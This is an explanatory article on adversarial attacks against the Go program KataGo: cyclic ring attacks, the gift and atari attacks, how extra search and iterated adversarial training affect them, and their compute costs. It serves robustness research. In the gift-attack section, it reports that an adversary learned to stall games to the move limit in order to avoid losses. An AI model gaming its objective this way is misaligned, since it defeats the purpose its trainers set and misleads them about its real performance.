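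In the third game, on 21 July, KataGo opened on a different point, which it had often chosen in practice games. Shin could still have aimed for the sequence from game 2. But according to Chosun Online, he told reporters that he didn't want to win the same way twice, so he opened differently too. He concentrated on territory and won by 11.5 points after 221 moves. IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that his estimated winning chances never fell below 95%.

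Shin won twice with the same general approach, keeping the lead that the handicap gave him. This doesn't meet the definition of a blind spot, because nobody has reported a position in these games where KataGo made a mistake that an ordinary amateur would have avoided. The estimates during the games were also very different from those in a cyclic attack, where the program's own estimates show it winning when it has already lost. Computer analysis correctly put Shin ahead from the first move of both games he won, with about a 99% chance of winning, though in game 2 the figure dropped to 89% at one stage before recovering.

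Shin did suggest another kind of weakness. He said KataGo seems "too perfect" because it doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. He may be right, because KataGo's search models the opponent as replying much as KataGo would. It is therefore unlikely to choose a move that fails against the best reply, even if a tired human might miss that reply. This would be a lasting feature of the program, and a player with a handicap could benefit from it in every game. But it only makes KataGo worse at catching up and doesn't give an opponent a way to take the lead. Shin still believes that nobody can beat such a program without a handicap.

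The match also didn't test whether the long sequence from game 2 would have worked again, since Shin chose not to repeat it. Two wins in three games are compatible with a true win rate between 9% and 99%. Shin said after the match that he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

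## Does more search or faster hardware remove the weakness?

More search weakens the cyclic attack, but nobody has found an amount that stops it. The original adversary still won 72% of its games when KataGo used ten million visits per move. Faster hardware helps only by allowing more visits in the same time. Some other attacks stop working after a few dozen or a few thousand visits. Whether search stops an attack seems to depend on how much is needed to reach positions that the network judges correctly.

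### Why averaging doesn't correct a shared error

Tree search scores a move by averaging the network's estimates for the positions that follow it. Suppose each estimate is wrong by a shared amount *b* plus a random amount with standard deviation *σ*, and the random amounts are independent. The expected squared error of an average over *n* positions is then

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If *σ* is 0.2 and *b* is 0, the typical error falls from 0.2 for one position to 0.02 for a hundred and 0.0002 for a million. If *b* is 0.9, the error stays at about 0.9 however many positions the search evaluates.

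A ring that can no longer avoid capture is close to the second case. Say the value network gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning in every position where the ring is still on the board, although the true chance is 0. The average for a move that ignores the danger stays at 99% until the search reaches positions where the ring is gone, or where the network's estimate accounts for the coming capture. If a share *f* of the visits reaches such positions and the network values them at about 0, the average becomes 0.99(1 − *f*). For a defensive move with an average of 95% to score higher, *f* has to exceed about 4%.

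That share can rise quickly once the search has found the capture. The selection rule also picks the opponent's moves, so when the capture starts to look good for the opponent, the search visits it more often, and those visits lower KataGo's average further. A search can therefore show almost no sign of danger in its first million visits and then switch moves during the second million.

### How many visits a refutation takes

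The following example is simplified and uses made-up numbers. In some position of the search tree it is the opponent's turn, and one move, the refutation, starts the capture of KataGo's ring. The policy network gives this move a probability *P* of 0.001. Its value looks worse for the opponent than that of their favourite move by *Δ* = 0.1. With the constant *c* in the selection rule set to 1, the search first tries the refutation when the exploration term makes up the difference:

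$$P\sqrt{N} \approx \Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \approx \left(\frac{\Delta}{P}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.1}{0.001}\right)^2 = 10{,}000$$

Here *N* is the number of visits to the position where the opponent has to choose. The calculation leaves out the favourite's small exploration term. Including it would raise the result to about 12,000.

Trying the move once may not be enough. The network evaluates the new position, and if it still thinks the ring is safe, the refutation still looks 0.1 worse. Every visit to the move also shrinks its exploration term, so the next one takes longer to come. After *N* visits to the position, the refutation has received roughly

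$$n \approx \frac{P\sqrt{N}}{\Delta} = \frac{\sqrt{N}}{100}$$

visits of its own, which is about ten after a million. If the network recognises the danger one move later, ten visits are plenty. The refutation's value rises, and the search soon spends most of its visits on it.

Now suppose the capture needs a second move that looks just as bad to the network, after KataGo's reply to the first. The position where the opponent has to find this second move needs about 10,000 visits of its own before the search tries it. For the first refutation to collect 10,000 visits, √*N* has to be a million, so *N* has to be 10<sup>12</sup>. In general, if *N<sub>k</sub>* is the number of visits needed to try the last of *k* such moves in a row,

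$$N_k \approx \left(\frac{\Delta}{P}\right)^2 N_{k-1}^{\,2}, \qquad N_0 = 1$$

A third move of this kind would raise the requirement to 10<sup>28</sup> visits. With a policy probability of 0.01 instead of 0.001, one such move takes 100 visits, two take a million, and three take 10<sup>14</sup>.

Real positions are usually less extreme. The policy network won't give every move of the capture such a low probability, and its value estimates may begin to change before the sequence ends. But the example shows why the same increase in search can expose one trap and make no difference to another. It also shows that search must succeed eventually, because the exploration term of an untried move keeps growing with √*N*, and that KataGo would play perfectly with unlimited visits.

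### The last chance to save the ring

Wang and colleagues measured how much search KataGo needs in practice. They used the ten positions from lost games mentioned earlier, each KataGo's last chance to win. Kellin Pelrine had chosen positions with fairly clear right and wrong moves. Wang and colleagues increased the search and recorded which move KataGo ranked first. Some of these moves were inconclusive, typically a threat the adversary has to answer, which only postpones the decision.

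| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

More search clearly helps here, and a patient user can run 500,000 visits. But the improvement isn't perfectly steady. In one position, KataGo ranked a winning move first at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one at 100,000, and a winning one again at 250,000.

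These positions came from games against the older cyclic adversary, which was trained against at most 256 visits. The final version sets deeper traps. The team took 25 of the older version's wins and 25 of the final version's wins against KataGo at ten million visits, and counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the ring and its capture. The average was 6.4 moves for the older version and 8.4 for the final one, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.014). Part of the difference could come from selection, because KataGo with more search loses only when the trap is well hidden. Wang's team considers this selection effect small, because the adversary won most of its games even at ten million visits.

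The shortest traps in the first group were six that were only three moves long. KataGo solved five of them with 500,000 visits and needed between 1 and 2.5 million for the sixth. All the sampled traps that worked at ten million visits were at least five moves long. The number of moves therefore affects how hard a trap is to see, but in the simplified example the probability of each move mattered just as much.

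The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits in each. It chose a losing move in all five. Five positions from lost games are too few and too selective to measure how common such traps are, but they show that a thousand times as much search isn't always enough.

### Win rates in whole games

The next table gives the cyclic adversary's results against the original KataGo, without the passing rule or any retraining. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the number of games.

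| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | Compatible win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

The fall from 97.3% to 82% is too large to be chance, but the fall from 82% to 72% is only five games out of 50 and might be chance. An appendix to the same paper gives 76.7% for ten million visits, which also lies within the interval. The last two rows slightly understate what so many visits could achieve, because KataGo used many threads in those games, which tends to weaken a search of the same number of visits.

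Win rates are a poor measure of progress when they start near 100%, so converting them into Elo points with the formula used earlier gives a clearer picture. The points describe only the contest between these two programs and don't imply a rating for either. The adversary's lead falls from 623 points at 4,096 visits to 263 at a million and 164 at ten million, or about 41 points for each doubling of the search. KataGo gains far more against ordinary opponents, nearly 150 points per doubling, based on the estimate by Wang and colleagues that a 2019 network would gain 834 points between 1,600 and 80,000 visits. More search therefore improves KataGo's play against the adversary, but at less than a third of the usual rate.

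Even this slower improvement may come only partly from better judgement of rings. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies without accounting for its search, so the predictions become less accurate as the search grows. More search also moves KataGo's play further from the play the adversary trained against. And KataGo might survive only because deeper search happens to make it form fewer rings. Wang's team compares this to a person who dislikes mushrooms and so rarely eats a poisonous one, whether or not they can recognise it.

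The adversary's own mistakes also affected its win rate. At a million visits, it let a trapped ring escape in five games. If it had won those games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%. The measured decline therefore probably overstates how much safer the extra search made KataGo. The experiment on single positions avoids this problem because it doesn't involve the adversary, and it still showed a real improvement.

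### Attacks that fade and attacks that persist

Tseng and colleagues repeated the comparison for networks that had had some form of adversarial training, testing each against a new adversary trained to beat it. The table adds one result from Wang's team, for the May 2023 network. The "nine-round network" is a version of KataGo that Tseng's team retrained against nine adversaries in succession. The last column converts the win rates as before.

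| Victim | Attack | With less search | With more search | Points lost per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | cyclic | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 | 54 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 70 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic, large oblong ring | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 37 |
| Nine-round network | cyclic, small inner group | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 30 |
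| Nine-round network | cyclic, "atari" version | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 268 |
| Nine-round network | cyclic, "stalling" version | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 304 |

In the first four rows, the adversary loses between 30 and 70 points per doubling, much as it did against the original KataGo. In the last two it loses around 300, and an attack that nearly always worked becomes almost useless against eight times as much search. Tseng and colleagues found the same division when they tested inference-compute robustness. The strongest adversaries took more search to overcome than a copy of the victim did, but the "atari" and gift attacks did not. In the gift attack, the December 2023 network gives away two stones for no reason. This attack won 91% of its games at 512 visits, but it also won less often at higher counts.

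The "atari" attack is named after the Go term for a stone or group that the opponent can capture on the next move. The adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari while it surrounds a ring of the victim's stones, which are connected across gaps that normally can't be cut. When the adversary threatens to cut at one gap, the victim closes it, and the adversary captures the whole ring on its next move. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones in atari instead. Because the capture comes immediately, a search needs to find only one unexpected move. The deeper traps at ten million visits required the search to look several moves ahead, which takes much more computation.

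The pass attack described earlier may have failed against programs searching with as few as 32 visits for a similar reason. Two passes end the game, so a search only two moves deep can reach the true result and show that passing loses.

These explanations fit the attacks but don't let us predict which kind an adversary will find. All six adversaries Tseng's team discusses trained against victims with at most 512 visits, yet three of their attacks still worked at far higher counts and three did not. One possible explanation is that the successful adversaries had more training. Another is that they started from adversaries that could already beat a strong victim with plenty of search, whereas the gift and "atari" adversaries started from an early one that could beat KataGo only when KataGo played without search. The "stalling" adversary doesn't fit the second explanation, because it started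 from the finished cyclic adversary and its attack still failed at the higher counts.

The attacks that fade still won games when the adversary searched less than its victim, so their success wasn't just a result of searching more. The adversaries had used 600 visits against the victim's 512. When Tseng's team took away the adversaries' search altogether, the gift, "atari" and "stalling" attacks still won 13% to 29% of their games. With 64 visits they won 55% to 91%, although a player with an eighth of its opponent's search would normally have little chance.

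Even if one attack fades as the victim searches more, another may still work at high visit counts. The adversary in the fourth row won 42% of its games against the nine-round network at 65,536 visits. If Tseng's team had tested that network only against the "atari" and "stalling" attacks, they could have concluded that 4,096 visits were enough to protect it. The December 2023 network, also at 65,536 visits, lost 27% of its games to the adversary trained against it, but 35% to the one trained against the later network of May 2024.

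Attacks do take more computing power to find when the program under attack searches more. The "atari" adversary needed slightly more than four times as much training to reach a similar win rate against a program using four times as many visits, mainly because each training game became slower. But a developer can't rely on more search for protection, since an adversary trained against a program using 512 visits may also win against one using 65,536.

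### When more search makes the answer worse

In games against an adversary, it is hard to separate the victim's errors from its opponent's. Husna and Müller avoided this problem with their endgame puzzles, for which another program can prove the best move. Most of the board is already settled in these puzzles, and the rest consists of small, independent fights. The program works out the exact value of each fight and then finds the best order to play them in. It can handle solutions more than 60 moves long.

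The hardest test used 22 problems from a 1994 book on the mathematics of Go by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point if both sides play perfectly. Most of the problems have only one or two winning moves. The researchers tested the problems in their original form and in a modified form that separates the fights more clearly. They also made two easier sets from positions that arise during perfect play and from parts of one of the problems. They ran every test five times and averaged the results.

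| Test set | Positions | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect play | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Parts of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The first 100 visits helped most on the hard problems. Husna and Müller then doubled the limit ten times, to 102,400 visits. The strong network's success rate rose at first and then began to fall. A much smaller and weaker network improved steadily, but even at 102,400 visits its success rate on the hard problems was only about 60%, lower than the strong network's at 100 visits.

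Two of the problems show how a longer search can fail. In the first, only one move wins. KataGo's estimate for that move rose during the search and then fell, and after 25,600 visits nearly all further visits went to a losing move to which the policy network had originally given a low probability. So the search overcame the policy network's preference, but the value network led it to another wrong move. KataGo had still not found the winning move after more than 200,000 visits.

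The second problem has four winning moves. After about 1,600 visits KataGo chose one of them, but with more search that move's estimated value dropped and KataGo switched to a losing move. It estimated high winning chances for winning and losing moves alike, so its estimates didn't distinguish them. When the network gives nearly the same estimate for every move, small differences between its errors determine which move the search selects, and more visits may lead it to the wrong one.

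Husna and Müller think KataGo's network hasn't learned the relative values of moves in long corridors, narrow strips of open points along which both sides can still gain territory. It often prefers a simple capture that is worth slightly less. With 500 visits per move, KataGo kept a winning position 90.8% of the time in games against the solver that started from positions in perfect play.

Because the solver's answers are proven, the study gives unusually clear evidence that deeper search can replace a right move with a wrong one. But the hardest sets are small, with 22 problems each, and these errors aren't blind spots, since half-point problems from a mathematics book are hard for people too. The cyclic experiments, where the errors are far larger, showed improvement on the whole.

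### From visits to hours and hardware

Wang and colleagues say that ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, which is less than about 2,800 visits a second. ELF OpenGo used 80,000 visits per move against leading professionals. On DeepMind's own machines, AlphaZero made around 16,000 visits a second in Go, enough for nearly a million in the minute it had for each move.

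Korea JoongAng Daily reports that KataGo could consider 26,000 variations within its 20-second limit on the machine it used against Shin Jin-seo in July 2026. If a variation means a visit, that is 1,300 visits a second. This reading is at least plausible, since the rate is roughly half the upper limit that Wang's team implies for a home computer. But the newspaper doesn't define "variation", which could also mean a whole sequence of moves, and it names neither the hardware nor the network.

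The next table shows how long each search would take at that speed and at AlphaZero's if the speed stayed constant and memory didn't run out.

| Visits per move | At 1,300 visits a second | At 16,000 visits a second |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 3 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 65,536 | 50 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 13 minutes | 1 minute |
| 10,000,000 | 2 hours | 10 minutes |
| 1,000,000,000 | 9 days | 17 hours |

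The match machine would have needed to be almost 400 times as fast to make ten million visits within 20 seconds. Even at that speed, the original KataGo would have lost most of its games to the cyclic adversary. The network that played Shin may have been less vulnerable, because the KataGo project had been training on ring positions for more than three years by then.

The time a visit takes also depends on the network. On the same computer, Husna and Müller's strong network needed 64.1 seconds to search 126 positions with 100 visits each, while the smaller, weak network needed 1.2 seconds. A developer could get about 50 times as many visits from the same hardware by using the weak network, but the endgame results show that this can be a very bad trade. Visit counts are therefore more useful for comparing searches with one network than for comparing programs.

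Wang's team concludes that search "is not a practical defense" against the cyclic attack, but also that it is a valid way to make a program more robust. The evidence is consistent with both conclusions. It makes sense to use as much search as possible to reduce losses to an existing attack. In several cases, more search cut the adversary's win rate by a quarter or more, and it almost completely stopped the weaker attacks.

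Relying on search alone would take an enormous amount of computation, though. If the adversary's lead over the original KataGo kept shrinking by 41 points with each doubling of visits, its win rate would fall to 50% at about 160 million visits and to 5% at about 10<sup>12</sup>. A computer that takes an hour for ten million visits would need more than ten years per move to reach 10<sup>12</sup>, and one a thousand times as fast would still need about four days. These figures are rough extrapolations from three win rates, two of them based on 50 games, and the true trend could be faster or slower.

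An attacker could also use faster hardware. The original adversary beat a defender searching ten million visits, though it had never trained against more than 131,072, and faster hardware would let it train against much deeper search. The attacker has to do that training only once, while the defender has to run the extra search on every move of every game.

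## Does retraining on the attack remove it?

Retraining a network on an attack stops that attack, but it hasn't removed the underlying weakness. Researchers tested several retrained versions of KataGo against newly trained adversaries, and every version lost many of its games, usually to another form of the cyclic attack. The latest network they tested dates from May 2024. No published attack on KataGo's current networks is known.

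### Repairs for one known fault

Go programs had well-known faults before anyone discovered the cyclic attack, and developers repaired several of them one at a time. Wang and colleagues list the main ones, drawing largely on discussions with Wu. One is misjudging ladders, which can run for dozens of moves and may depend on a stone on the far side of the board. Programs make this mistake even with thousands of visits per move. Wu solved this for KataGo by writing a separate routine that works out ladders and gives the result to the network as part of its input.

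He also included liberty counts in KataGo's input. Networks sometimes failed to notice that the opponent could capture a very large group on the next move, in positions where an intermediate player would have noticed. The counts make this mistake less common.

Both repairs required someone who knew about the fault and could write an exact rule for it. As Wang's team points out, this approach doesn't help with a fault that nobody has noticed or one whose rule is too hard to write. A rule for large rings is probably too hard. A program can easily count a ring's liberties, but whether the ring survives also depends on its eyes and on the strength of the stones around it.

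For Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, Wu added a large collection of the opening's variations to KataGo's training. According to Tseng and colleagues, KataGo starts 14% of its self-play games from special positions, including these, that ordinary self-play rarely reaches. They trained their own network from scratch, without KataGo's collection. Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, played the Flying Dagger against it, took a large early lead when the network misplayed the opening, and won. They asked him to avoid the opening in a second game, and he lost. Two games are little evidence by themselves, but early versions of KataGo had the same weakness until Wu added the positions. This repair didn't need an exact rule, but someone still had to know which opening caused the problem and collect its variations.

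Wu's training on the Japanese problem of 1713, number 120 in the collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*, used even more human knowledge. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, about a sixth of the games devoted to the problem began from its opening position, and the rest began partway through solutions people had proposed or lines KataGo had preferred in the first days. Wu wanted KataGo to be able to analyse the human solutions, and he wasn't sure that a program could learn the problem at all. He also set the komi of each game to KataGo's current estimate of a fair value, so that one point could decide the result. Ordinary games made up the remaining 30% of the training, to preserve KataGo's normal play.

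Most of the week seems to have been necessary, because KataGo found one of the strangest moves in the human solution only in the last few days. By the end it also proposed new moves in the main line, which changed the estimated result from a Black win by three points to a White win by one or two. In some lines it still needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on what seemed to be the right move.

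Wu used 28 GPUs for a week on a single problem. That is 196 GPU-days, more than a third of the 513 that KataGo's entire 19-day run had taken, and it produced a separate network. The introduction to Go Magic's interview with Wu still lists problem 120, along with circular groups, among the things that Go programs struggle with.

In 2019, three years before the cyclic attack, Wu ended his account of the project by asking whether there was a more general way to fix such weaknesses. He suspected they came from insufficient exploration during training and a lack of robustness in what networks learn.

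### KataGo's training on ring positions

In mid-December 2022, after Wang's team had published an early version of the cyclic attack, Wu began to include ring positions in KataGo's training. He picked positions by hand from the adversary's games and had KataGo start some of its self-play games from them. He also spent several hours adding what he called contrastive examples, according to a message that Wang and colleagues quote. These show the same group with different numbers of liberties, or with different numbers of eyes that look false but are real, because a network trained only on rings that die might learn that all rings die.

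About 0.08% of self-play games started from these positions, and Wu wrote that he would see "if that tiny rate has any effect". Online players then found other arrangements of rings that KataGo misjudged. Wu added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

The tiny rate had a large effect. The original cyclic adversary had won all 50 test games against the last network before the change, with KataGo using 200 visits per move. Against the May 2023 network, it won only 118 of 2,000 games (5.9%) when KataGo didn't search, and none of 400 when KataGo used 1,600 visits. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, reports that KataGo had also become better at defending the ring itself. Networks of three designs improved at roughly the same rate for a given amount of training data.

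This defence took very little computing. By the estimates of Tseng and colleagues, the last network before the change had taken 23,099 GPU-days to train and the May 2023 network 25,888. If games from ring positions take as much computing as other games, a share of 0.08% of the difference is

$$0.0008 \times (25{,}888 - 23{,}099) \approx 2.2 \text{ GPU-days}$$

Even a 0.3% share would be only about 8 GPU-days. The main obstacle was knowing which positions to choose. Wu needed the adversary's games for that, and the adversary had taken 2,223 GPU-days to train.

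In 2023 Wu announced on Reddit that KataGo "should be partially resistant to cyclic groups now". Wang's team trained the cyclic adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, this time against networks that had trained on ring positions. Its win rate against the May 2023 network, playing with 4,096 visits, rose to 47% over 400 games. It still won by capturing a ring, but the ring was now in the middle of one side of the board instead of in the corner.

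The new version of the adversary won 56% of its games against the old KataGo (212 of 380), down from 97.3%, so it had partly replaced one version of the attack with another. It also won 13% of its games against a network of a newer design that had trained on the same KataGo games.

Two crashes interrupted this extra training, and the team stopped it for a conference deadline while the win rate was still rising. They guessed from the curve that a win rate above 90% might take about 10,000 GPU-days. The original adversary had needed about 1,200 GPU-days to pass 90% against the version of KataGo with the passing rule. This suggested that even a small amount of training on rings had made KataGo much harder to exploit, and the team thought that much more of it might make an attack require too much computing power to carry out. Later attacks needed less computing power than the team had guessed.

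### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues next attacked KataGo's strongest network of December 2023, which had received about 3.3 times as much training on ring positions as the May network. To find a different kind of attack, they went back to an early version of the cyclic adversary that hadn't yet specialised in rings. After another 1,697 GPU-days of training, it won 91% of its games against the December network at 512 visits, without capturing a ring.

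The attack revives a group that should be dead. The adversary has a one-eyed group inside KataGo's territory, next to a small space that contains a single KataGo stone. KataGo adds a second stone there, though it could leave the space alone or connect its stone to safety, and the adversary captures both by placing one stone of its own. Recapturing that stone would stop the space from becoming a second eye, but it would also restore the exact board from before KataGo added its stone, so the ko rule forbids it. KataGo has to play elsewhere first, and the adversary uses its next turn to complete the second eye.

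*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes one game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its winning chance at 98%. The adversary placed stones inside KataGo's territory, notably at moves 117 and 127, which KataGo would have captured with correct play. KataGo first gave away two stones at move 206, which did no immediate harm. Giving away stones became dangerous after move 263, when the adversary formed an eye at the top of the board. KataGo gave away two more stones there at move 344. The adversary captured them, and two moves later its group was alive. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it repeated the mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost.

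KataGo would gain nothing from the gift even if the rules allowed the recapture. Its training included this version of the ko rule, but its input marks only the moves that the rule forbids in the current position, and here the ban takes effect two moves later. The network has to anticipate the ban, and it apparently hasn't learned to do so in this shape.

Finding the attack took some supervision. During training, the adversary learned to prolong games with ko fights until they reached the 900-move limit, when the computer scored the board as it stood. At one stage, 59% of games ended this way. The researchers worried that the adversary would learn to stall in positions it would lose if play continued. They began to count games that reached the limit as losses, and later as worse than any ordinary loss, and the stalling stopped.

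The gift adversary didn't win a single game against the June 2022 network, even when that network used only 4 visits. Yet Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions that the adversary had exploited in the December network. The adversary had probably specialised in steering the December network into those positions. An old adversary's failure to beat a network is therefore weak evidence that the network is sound.

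Pelrine copied the gift attack when KataGo played without search, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. He could prepare the right shapes, but KataGo no longer offered the stones. For the attack to work, it seems that KataGo's search has to rate the gift highly enough to choose it, but spend too few visits on that part of the board to find the next few moves. With more visits, these conditions become harder for a person to arrange, and eventually for the adversary too.

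### New rings in December 2023 and May 2024

The December 2023 network was also still vulnerable to cyclic attacks. Tseng's team kept training the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network, switching to newer KataGo networks as they appeared. After 1,098 more GPU-days, the adversary won 65% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits. It nearly always built the same shape inside the ring, whereas the original adversary's shapes varied. The researchers suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer weaknesses, so the adversary had to aim for one that remained.

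In February 2024, Wu added positions from this cyclic adversary and from the gift adversary to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic adversary's win rate fell to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. KataGo learned to defend against these attacks faster than it had against the original attack.

The team then trained the 2023 adversary further, against the May 2024 network, for 293 GPU-days. It learned to build larger, oblong rings and won 75% of its games when the victim used 4,096 visits. The team stopped training before the win rate levelled off, because games against a victim with so many visits had become slow to generate.

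The table compares the computing power used to train these attacks. The total includes training for any earlier adversary that the new one started from, and the share is that total as a fraction of the estimated computing power used to train the network under attack.

| Network | Attack | New GPU-days | Total GPU-days | Share of victim's training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | original cyclic | 2,223 | 2,223 | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits |
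| May 2023 | cyclic, side of board | 1,155 | 3,378 | 13% | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| December 2023 | cyclic, fixed inner shape | 1,098 | 4,476 | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| December 2023 | gift | 1,697 | about 1,860 | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
| May 2024 | cyclic, large oblong ring | 293 | 3,671 | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits |

The last of the new attacks took the least computing power to train, although its victim had received 4.7 times as much training on ring positions as the May 2023 network. If training on rings were steadily removing the weakness, later attacks should have needed more computing power. Better training settings and a simpler sequence of opponents may explain part of the reduction. Tseng and colleagues think the previous adversary had also settled by chance on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve. The new adversary did better than the previous one even against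 the December 2023 network. A network therefore isn't necessarily hard to attack because one attack took a lot of computing power, since another may take much less.

Pelrine's attempts to copy the two cyclic attacks support the same conclusion. Retraining had made one version very hard for a person to carry out but left the other fairly easy. With the fixed inner shape, he failed more than 20 times before he beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits. He succeeded only when he arranged a final threat that both cut off a valuable group of KataGo's stones attached to the ring and filled one of the ring's last liberties. KataGo may have overlooked the danger to the ring because the move was natural for other reasons. With the large ring, Pelrine beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

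### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu added positions after other people had found an attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to both find attacks and train against them, in a procedure they call iterated adversarial training. They started with KataGo's June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim to beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved victim.

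They trained the victim on games against the adversary instead of hand-picked positions. This teaches a particular defence less efficiently, but it doesn't need an expert to identify the attack. They also gave the attack far more weight. The victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself.

The figure of 18% came from a trial of different mixtures. When self-play supplied 80% of the training data or less, the network often lost a good deal of ordinary strength. At 95% or more, it learned the defence slowly. The researchers therefore aimed for 90%. A self-play game provides about twice as much data for the policy network as a game against the adversary, because the victim learns only from its own moves in the adversary's games. If 82% of games are self-play, their share of the data is

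$$\frac{2\times 0.82}{2\times 0.82 + 0.18} \approx 0.90$$

The next table gives the computing that each side used, and how the adversary attacked after that round. Every adversary still captured a ring.

| Round | Victim's GPU-days | Adversary's GPU-days | Group inside the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | small and alive |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | very large |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | less consistent shapes |
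| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | small, on the edge of the adversary's territory |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | as in round 4 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | as in round 4 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | usually contains two or three kos |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | usually contains one ko |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | small diamond |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

At 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included the games from every previous round. But the victims rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though the adversaries otherwise play Go very badly, and the victims were still easy to beat when they used almost no search. In the last round, longer training raised the victim's win rate at 8 visits from 49% to 74%, but its win rate at the 300 visits used in training stayed at about 97%.

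The final victim could therefore handle every earlier attack, but the ninth adversary, which trained against it, won 59% of their games at 4,096 visits and still did well at much higher visit counts. Including the training it inherited from earlier rounds, this adversary took 7,337 GPU-days to train, or 26% of the victim's total.

A fairer test of the defence would use an attacker without access to the adversaries and victims from the nine rounds. Tseng's team simulated this with the "atari" adversary, which won 81% of its games against the final victim at 512 visits. Its training took a total of 1,401 GPU-days, or 5% of the compute used to train the victim. The "stalling" adversary, which passes on its first few turns before setting up a ring, won 91% at 512 visits. It needed only 211 GPU-days beyond those used for the original cyclic adversary, which brought its total to 9% of the victim's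 training compute.

Neither outsider could win more than about one game in twenty at 4,096 visits, and further training didn't help. This is an improvement over the original KataGo. The first cyclic adversary became very effective against that version at 4,096 visits, with less training than the "atari" adversary received. However, the first adversary had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found an effective strategy, so the "atari" adversary might have done the same with still more training.

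The victims of rounds five, six and eight also looked fairly robust at first, because the adversaries trained against them won few games with 16 visits or more. But the ninth adversary beat all three. The earlier adversaries had probably got stuck on a weak attack, and two of them had relatively little training. If the experiment had ended after the eighth round, its last victim would have seemed much safer than it was.

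The defence also made the network somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the original network won 66% of its games against the final victim, whose estimated rating was 107 points lower. The final victim's rating of 5,017 was still far above any human player's, so a user who cares about attacks might accept the loss. The passing rule had lowered the rating by only about 30 points, but it blocked only one simple attack. KataGo's official networks continued to get stronger during the same period, with ring positions making up a few tenths of a per cent of the games.

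### Can a defender get ahead?

Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 18 GPU-days on attack for every one on defence. This seems at first to favour the defender, who can stop most of a known, unchanging attack with little computing, as Wu also did with a few GPU-days' worth of games. It suggests that a developer could train KataGo on a much larger collection of attacks, until few useful ones remain. Tseng and colleagues consider this possible, and see the amount of computing needed to find attacks as the main obstacle. A method that needed less computing would allow many more rounds.

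There is some evidence that defences also protect against attacks outside the training data. Over the first four rounds, the victims became steadily better at resisting the cyclic adversary with the fixed inner shape, which they had not trained against. The final victim lost only 5% of its games against it. But that adversary depended on one narrow form of the attack, so it may simply have been poorly suited to a different network.

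The ninth adversary won 66% of its games against the December 2023 network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096, although it had never trained against that network. Wu's positions and the nine rounds of training were separate defences that used different data and different networks, but they had at least one gap in common.

The ratio of 18 to 1 also leaves out computing power that the defender can't avoid using. A network can train against an attack only after someone has found it, so the defender has to train attackers as well. Including the original adversary and the eight that followed it, the final victim took about 6,600 GPU-days more than the network it started from, and only 282 of them went into the defence itself. An attacker who didn't need to win at high visit counts beat the defence with 1,401 GPU-days.

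The ratio also depends on how long the researchers chose to train each side, so it is not a fixed property of Go. They stopped several adversaries early to save computing. They also think they could have saved about 420 GPU-days in the fourth round, where an unsuitable choice of opponents slowed the adversary. Without that mistake, the ratio would have been nearer 17 to 1. They trained the first victim for 61 GPU-days, and used 47 of those trying to improve a win rate that had already levelled off.

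Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage, because their method always found a successful attack, often with only a small fraction of the victim's training. For the networks they tested, this is better supported than the more hopeful view that enough rounds of retraining might eventually deal with every attack. That might happen if a few dozen kinds of ring cover nearly everything an adversary can do. Nine rounds weren't enough to tell, and the adversary was still finding new forms at the end.

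### KataGo's defence in 2026

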